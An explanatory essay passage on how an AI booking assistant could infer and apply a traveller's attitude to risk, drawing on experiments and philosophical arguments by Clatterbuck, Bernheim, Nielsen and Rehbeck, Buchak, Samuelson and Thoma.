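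Mistaken beliefs can also look like a risk attitude. Suppose a traveller chooses a certain 14-hour journey over one with a 60 percent chance of taking 8 hours and a 40 percent chance of taking 20. The uncertain journey averages 12.8 hours, so an observer would conclude that the traveller is risk averse. But if the traveller thought the chance of 8 hours was only 45 percent, they expected it to average 14.6 hours, and a risk-neutral person with that belief would have made the same choice. An assistant with better data on delays should correct the belief rather than imitate the traveller and repeat the mistake.

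How the assistant learns from records therefore matters. The simplest form of imitation copies past actions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the preferences behind those actions, which lets the system act sensibly in new situations, but only if it correctly represents what the person knew and could do. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest pairing records with questions about specific decisions, such as which of two trades the user now thinks was better.

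Once the assistant makes the bookings, its records will mostly show its own choices. A traveller who accepts them may approve of the risks or may not have looked closely. To keep learning, the assistant would need to offer real alternatives occasionally.

### Population averages

For a user with no history, a developer could start from what people generally do, such as how much they spend on insurance, and adjust as evidence about the user comes in. This requires no effort from the user, and an adaptive questionnaire needs a starting point anyway. The overall average is a reasonable first guess, although a developer who knows little about a user may have reasons to be more cautious than the average suggests.

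Clatterbuck and colleagues also consider using demographic averages, for example by making the assistant more cautious for women. They worry that this would stereotype people and distribute benefits unevenly. The gain in accuracy would probably be small. If men's and women's average willingness to take risks differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, sex would account for about 1.5 percent of the variation between people, and a randomly chosen man would be bolder than a randomly chosen woman only 57 percent of the time.

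Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce hypothetical results from the broker Charles Schwab for three portfolios between 1970 and 2014. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $676,000 in the moderate one, though their worst losses were 14 percent and 32 percent respectively. An assistant that moved women from the moderate portfolio to the conservative one because of a small average difference between women and men would have cost many of them a lot of money.

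Demographic rules are also easy to get wrong. The German survey found that tall people and people with highly educated parents are more willing to take risks, but Clatterbuck and colleagues cite it for the claim that both groups tend to be more risk averse. A developer who relied on their summary would adjust the assistant in the wrong direction.

### Plain instructions

The traveller can tell an assistant built on a language model what they want. Their instructions can include reasons that a risk score would miss, such as a wedding they must not be late for, and are easy to change before each trip.

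Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of telling an assistant to make a restaurant reservation and "be risk averse". The assistant can't tell from this how risk averse to be. One traveller might mean that they would wait an extra hour to avoid a 5 percent risk, while another might mean that they would wait five hours. People who don't know their own attitude to risk, or can't describe it, will have trouble giving more precise instructions.

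Models also tend to overgeneralise from instructions. A user who asks for caution with restaurant bookings may not want the assistant to move their savings into bonds. To limit this, an assistant could attach each instruction to one kind of task and ask before applying it elsewhere.

More concrete instructions would help supply the missing amount. A traveller might say they would pay up to 50 dollars to avoid a 10 percent chance of missing a connection. If they weight outcomes by their probabilities, avoiding a missed connection is worth 500 dollars to them. The assistant could show which of today's tickets it would buy on that basis and let the traveller correct its choice.

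An assistant might also infer a person's attitude to risk from ordinary conversation, for instance if they keep asking about worst cases. Clatterbuck and colleagues know of no research on how risk attitudes show up in everyday language. Someone who asks this might be anxious, or might plan to take the risk and want to prepare for it.

The table compares the options, several of which can be combined. For example, a population average can provide the starting point for adaptive questions, and instructions can override the result for a particular trip.

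| Option | Effort for the traveller | Stability | Closeness to the real decision | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive questions | Low to moderate | Better than standard tasks in a US survey | Depends on the options offered | Simulations and a paid survey of 2,000 people |
| Practice rounds | High with dice, lower if simulated | Unclear | Moderate, since outcomes remain imaginary | One small experiment without a repetition-only group |
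| Response times | None for ordinary questions, high if they must be repeated | Varies between tasks | Same as the question | Better predictions in two datasets, little effect on estimates across 14 |
| Stated confidence | One extra question per choice | Unclear | Same as the question | Low confidence goes with answers that respond less to probabilities |
| 0 to 10 rating with five classes | One question | Fairly high for the rating, lower near class boundaries | Low for a general rating, higher for one about travel | Large surveys for the rating, no trial of the classes |
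| Choices between real tickets | Low | Depends on the number of bookings | Very high | A suggestion without a trial |
| Past behaviour | None with records, low without | Changes with circumstances | High if the decisions are similar | Valid in principle, but hard to separate from constraints and beliefs |
| Population averages | None | High for groups | Low | Large surveys that reveal little about any one person |
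| Plain instructions | Low | Depends on the wording | High if they name a specific trade-off | They can move a model in the right direction, but not by a set amount |

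## Which risk attitude should the system follow when the evidence conflicts?

Suppose a traveller rates their willingness to take risks at 8 out of 10 but has chosen the long layover on every past trip. When the assistant shows them how often short connections fail, they say they would like something in between. The assistant has to decide which ticket to buy from three conflicting pieces of evidence about the traveller's attitude to risk.

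### Words, bookings and second thoughts

The rating is a stated preference, which is what the person reports. The bookings show a revealed preference, which is what the person's choices imply. The change of mind is closer to a reflective preference, which is what the person would endorse after understanding the options and thinking them over.

Stated preferences leave the traveller in control, because they can see their rating and change it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a view on which an assistant harms its user by acting on a risk attitude that the user does not endorse. On that view, ignoring the rating harms the traveller even if the trip goes well. But a rating of 8 might only mean that the traveller feels bolder than their friends.

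The case for following the traveller's revealed preferences is that they have repeatedly given up the chance of a quick journey to avoid a very long one. However, their bookings may reflect an employer's rules or mistaken beliefs about delays. A series of choices can also harm the person who makes them. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment assistant that asks for approval of every trade. A cautious user approves only the safe trades and almost certainly ends up with much lower returns in the long run, which may be the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

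Reflective preferences would correct such errors, but nobody can observe them directly. A developer who claims to know what users would want on reflection may just be imposing their own taste for risk. To justify overriding a choice, the developer needs evidence that the choice was a mistake.

### Three tests for a bad choice

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, compare three ways of finding such evidence. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. An improvable choice is not necessarily a mistake. A traveller who picks a ticket by a rough rule to avoid ten minutes of arithmetic may be using their time sensibly, but an assistant that can do the arithmetic instantly could still choose a better ticket.

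A person can choose badly because they misunderstand the options, or because they understand them but fail to pick the best one by their own standards. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a person's aims wrong. If someone knows all the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact would prove them wrong. The same is true of a traveller who knows the odds and still hates the thought of a 20-hour journey.

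One test is to have people describe what each option could pay and how likely each payment is, and to discard choices that go with a wrong description. Another is to ask people how confident they are in their choices and to distrust those made with low confidence. The last, called pattern matching, is to look for the same behaviour in a similar task that has a right answer, such as Oprea's riskless mirrors of lotteries.

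The main experiment applied all three tests to choices by 999 Americans online. In a typical question, people chose between a sure amount and an 80 percent chance of 30 dollars. The sure amount was either one dollar above or one dollar below the gamble's expected value, so a risk-neutral person would take it half the time. Other questions divided both options' chances of winning by five, for example offering a 20 percent chance of 23 dollars or a 16 percent chance of 30. Someone who maximises expected utility would not change their choice, but people tend to choose the riskier option more often, which is called the common ratio effect. In the riskless versions, each option paid a fixed amount that people had to calculate, such as 0.8 × 30 dollars.

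| Test | Choices compared | Took the sure amount | Common ratio effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Options described correctly | 75% | 15 |
| | Options described wrongly | 67% | 8 |
| Confidence | Confidence of 50 or more out of 100 | 78% | 19 |
| | Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 |
| Pattern matching | Real gambles | 76% | 17 |
| | Riskless versions | 64% | 14 |

The tests give conflicting results about which choices need correcting. People who understood the options were more cautious than those who did not, so the understanding test gives no reason to treat caution as an error. The confidence test flags mostly bold choices, which suggests that boldness is the error. The evidence of pattern matching suggests that caution is the error, because people favoured the option labelled as safe even when neither option carried any risk. A developer could therefore use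 one test to make a traveller's assistant more cautious and another to make it bolder.

Bernheim and colleagues then examined what the confidence and pattern-matching tests measured. They asked 600 new participants to explain their least confident choices by rating eight possible reasons. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. Reasons that implied a better choice was possible, such as not having understood the options, were top-rated for only 22 percent. A traveller who picks the short layover and reports 40 percent confidence may only mean that the connection could fail. If the developer discards that answer, the traveller will look more cautious than they are. When participants were asked more precisely whether the choice was their best decision given their preferences, the share of reasons implying a better choice rose only to 38 percent.

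Pattern matching had a different problem, because some people mistook the riskless options for gambles. Those who described them that way chose the "safe" option 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for everyone else. In a follow-up with 1,200 people and a format close to Oprea's, half saw reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk. In the first set of tasks they completed, this group chose the riskless "safe" option 53 percent of the time, but still chose the sure amount over real gambles 76 percent of the time. This supports Oprea's critics, at least for these two patterns of choice.

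Caution may still reflect error, because the understanding test missed about a quarter of the wrong answers even in the riskless tasks, where it should work best. Some people described both payments correctly and still chose the smaller one, perhaps because they did not trust their own arithmetic.

The safest correction for an assistant is to clear up the traveller's misunderstanding and ask again. If the traveller thinks the short-layover journey can't take more than 16 hours, their answer is a poor guide to their attitude, and the assistant should tell them about the 20-hour outcome. It should not move their estimated attitude towards risk neutrality just because they felt unsure. A mirror question about a journey of guaranteed length should also check that the traveller knows the length is guaranteed. Otherwise they may answer as if it were a gamble, and the developer will mistake real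 caution for a dislike of complicated questions.

### Letting people correct themselves

The developer could instead let travellers decide which of their choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted their choices to follow six basic rules of decision theory. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. If someone selected a rule, the researchers might use it to choose a lottery for that person, with real money at stake. About 85 percent of people selected each rule, and about 10 percent selected its opposite.

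The participants then made 33 choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Whenever someone broke a rule they had selected, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47 percent of 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13 percent and changed nothing in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the changed choices as mistakes by the person's own standards.

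The rate differed widely between rules. People changed their choices in 66 percent of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34 percent of conflicts with independence. Independence, the rule that justifies averaging utilities, requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when the same third lottery is mixed into both. The common ratio effect violates this rule, and many of the Nairobi students also violated it in their choices on Allais's two pairs.

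An online follow-up with 500 people casts more doubt on the idea that people regard breaking independence as a mistake. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite, which has no appeal. Many may have gone along with whatever rule was on the screen. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. Those two included transitivity but not independence. They suggest, however, that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules.

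Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) found less support for the rules in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the absurd opposites, whose inclusion may have made the sensible rules look better, and let everyone revise all their choices. About 70 percent of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning that people did not endorse the rule and kept breaking it.

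The experiment's lotteries gave people who wanted to avoid regret a reason to break the rules. In one question, both lotteries offered a 20 percent chance of 30 euros, and the first had a slightly better chance of 9 euros. But if the computer drew certain numbers, the first lottery would pay nothing while the second paid 30. Someone who would regret missing out on the 30 euros might knowingly choose the second lottery despite its worse odds. But this was the only type of violation in which intentional cases did not clearly outnumber mistakes. The experiment also did not test the independence rule, so it does not settle the dispute about that rule.

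An assistant could borrow the method by showing a traveller two of their own answers that conflict and letting them change either, both or neither. This would remove some mistakes, but it would not determine how cautious the assistant should be, because a traveller who would pay 10 dollars to avoid a missed connection and one who would pay 1,000 dollars can both obey all six rules.

### Choosing for a stranger

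A new user may have given the assistant no evidence of their attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone else, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason, unless we know that the person's attitude is different, in which case we should use theirs.

In Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to what happens in the worse outcomes. A function $r(p)$ sets how much weight they give to a benefit that they receive with probability $p$. Expected utility corresponds to $r(p) = p$, and one risk-avoidant example is $r(p) = p^2$. The short-layover ticket guarantees a journey of at most 20 hours and adds a 40 percent chance of saving 12. If each hour is equally bad, someone with this function finds the ticket as burdensome as a sure journey of

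$$20 - 0.4^2 \times 12 = 18.1 \text{ hours}$$

The long-layover ticket comes to 15.7 hours by the same method, so this person strongly prefers it even though both tickets average 15.2 hours.

The words "within reason" exclude the extremes. Someone who never drives for fear of an accident may be consistent, but Buchak considers that attitude unreasonable. She does not think anyone can draw a precise line, so the developer has to choose one.

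Clatterbuck and colleagues quote Buchak's example of a carpool driver who discovers that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver would need every passenger's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but would not need permission to repair the seatbelts and arrive late, even if every passenger would rather have taken the risk. Buchak treats this asymmetry as part of ordinary morality and does not derive it from anything more basic.

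Clatterbuck and colleagues object that lost opportunities are harms too. A financial planner who is more cautious than a client reduces the client's chance of losing the original investment, but also the chance of earning a high return. The client can fairly complain about losing that chance. Treating the possible loss as the more serious harm already assumes a strong aversion to risk, so the default reflects the developer's own attitude.

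The seatbelt example is persuasive partly because it compares an injury with a short delay. Most bookings don't involve such unequal outcomes. If the most cautious reasonable traveller gets to the airport four hours before a flight and the typical one three, the principle would add ten hours of waiting a year for a typical traveller who takes ten flights. The principle also depends on what counts as knowing someone's attitude. A single lottery task is too unreliable to qualify, so a strict developer would leave almost everyone on the cautious setting. It seems better to reserve the principle for severe or irreversible outcomes, and elsewhere to start near the average and adjust as evidence comes in.

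### One bet or a hundred

Questions about risk usually describe a single decision, but an assistant may make hundreds of similar ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that pays 1,000 dollars on heads and costs 750 on tails. Many people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred. Clatterbuck and colleagues state that the average gain per bet is 250 dollars, but it is 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 750 = 125 dollars.

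| Number of bets | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | $875 | 50% | $750 |
| 10 | $1,250 | $2,767 | 38% | $7,500 |
| 100 | $12,500 | $8,750 | 7% | $75,000 |

A person who takes all hundred bets loses money overall only if 42 or fewer come up heads. As the number of bets increases, the standard deviation grows more slowly than the average total gain.

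The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963 that the smaller chance of a loss does not by itself justify accepting the series of 100 bets. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth the series could leave them with. After 99 bets they would want to refuse the last one, whatever had happened so far, so they would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning they would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

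This argument does not cover people who refuse the bet only because they are short of money. Someone with logarithmic utility ($\rho = 1$) refuses it only if they have less than 3,000 dollars. Someone with 50,000 dollars and the standard power function refuses it only if their $\rho$ is more than 16. They would then also refuse a coin flip between losing 2,200 dollars and winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the attitudes many people have to small and large bets are inconsistent. The abstract of the philosopher Johanna Thoma's Global Priorities Institute talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but doesn't determine which attitude should change.

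Buchak's theory allows a person to coherently refuse one bet and accept a hundred. Someone who values each dollar equally and has $r(p) = p^2$ values the single bet at −750 + 0.25 × 1,750, or about −313 dollars, but the series at about +7,600 dollars. But if they could stop at any point, they would want to refuse each bet as it came up. An assistant that asked for approval before each bet would therefore place none of them, while one that asked about the whole series would place them all.

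The assistant should therefore describe the whole series of choices when the person will face one. Suppose the journey with the short layover has a 45 percent chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20, for an average of 14.6 hours, compared with 15.2 for the long layover. Over 20 trips, the short layover would save 12 hours on average, but about 11 of the journeys would take 20 hours. A frequent flyer might accept that, but someone who flies once a year has less reason to. Someone who could not cope with several 20-hour journeys early on should not choose the short layover either, even if it would save time in the long run.

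### Whose series is it?

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the system acts for. If it acts for an individual user, it should reflect the considered judgements that people make in such situations, which are often risk averse, or let users choose a setting. If it acts for designers or regulators, who control many systems at once, they should judge the systems' choices together. A company with 10,000 customers faces a long series of choices even if each customer flies only once. Thoma argues that the only reasonable policy in this case is to be risk neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly produces better results overall.

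With the tickets above, buying the short layover for all 10,000 customers would save about 6,000 hours in total. If their delays are independent, the company can be almost certain of saving time overall. But about 5,500 customers would have a 20-hour journey, whereas nobody with the long layover would travel for more than 16 hours. The customers who arrive early can't give the hours they save to the others. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a short version of Thoma's argument, notes that the two perspectives can diverge in this way even when one user's choice has no effect on another's.

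Thoma gives two possible reasons for taking the individual's perspective. First, it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice they did not control and that makes sense only in aggregate. Second, where reasonable people disagree, a company or government should perhaps let each person decide instead of imposing one view. But individual settings can leave everyone worse off. If all owners of driverless cars choose a setting that favours their own safety, they may all like the result less than what a shared, more altruistic rule would have produced.

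The aggregate argument also holds only if the risks are largely independent. If one snowstorm can make thousands of customers miss their connections on the same day, adding customers does much less to make the total predictable. Even if delays are independent, the individual's perspective seems better for booking flights, because the traveller bears nearly all the consequences. The case for judging choices in aggregate is stronger for driverless cars, which also impose risks on people who never chose a setting.
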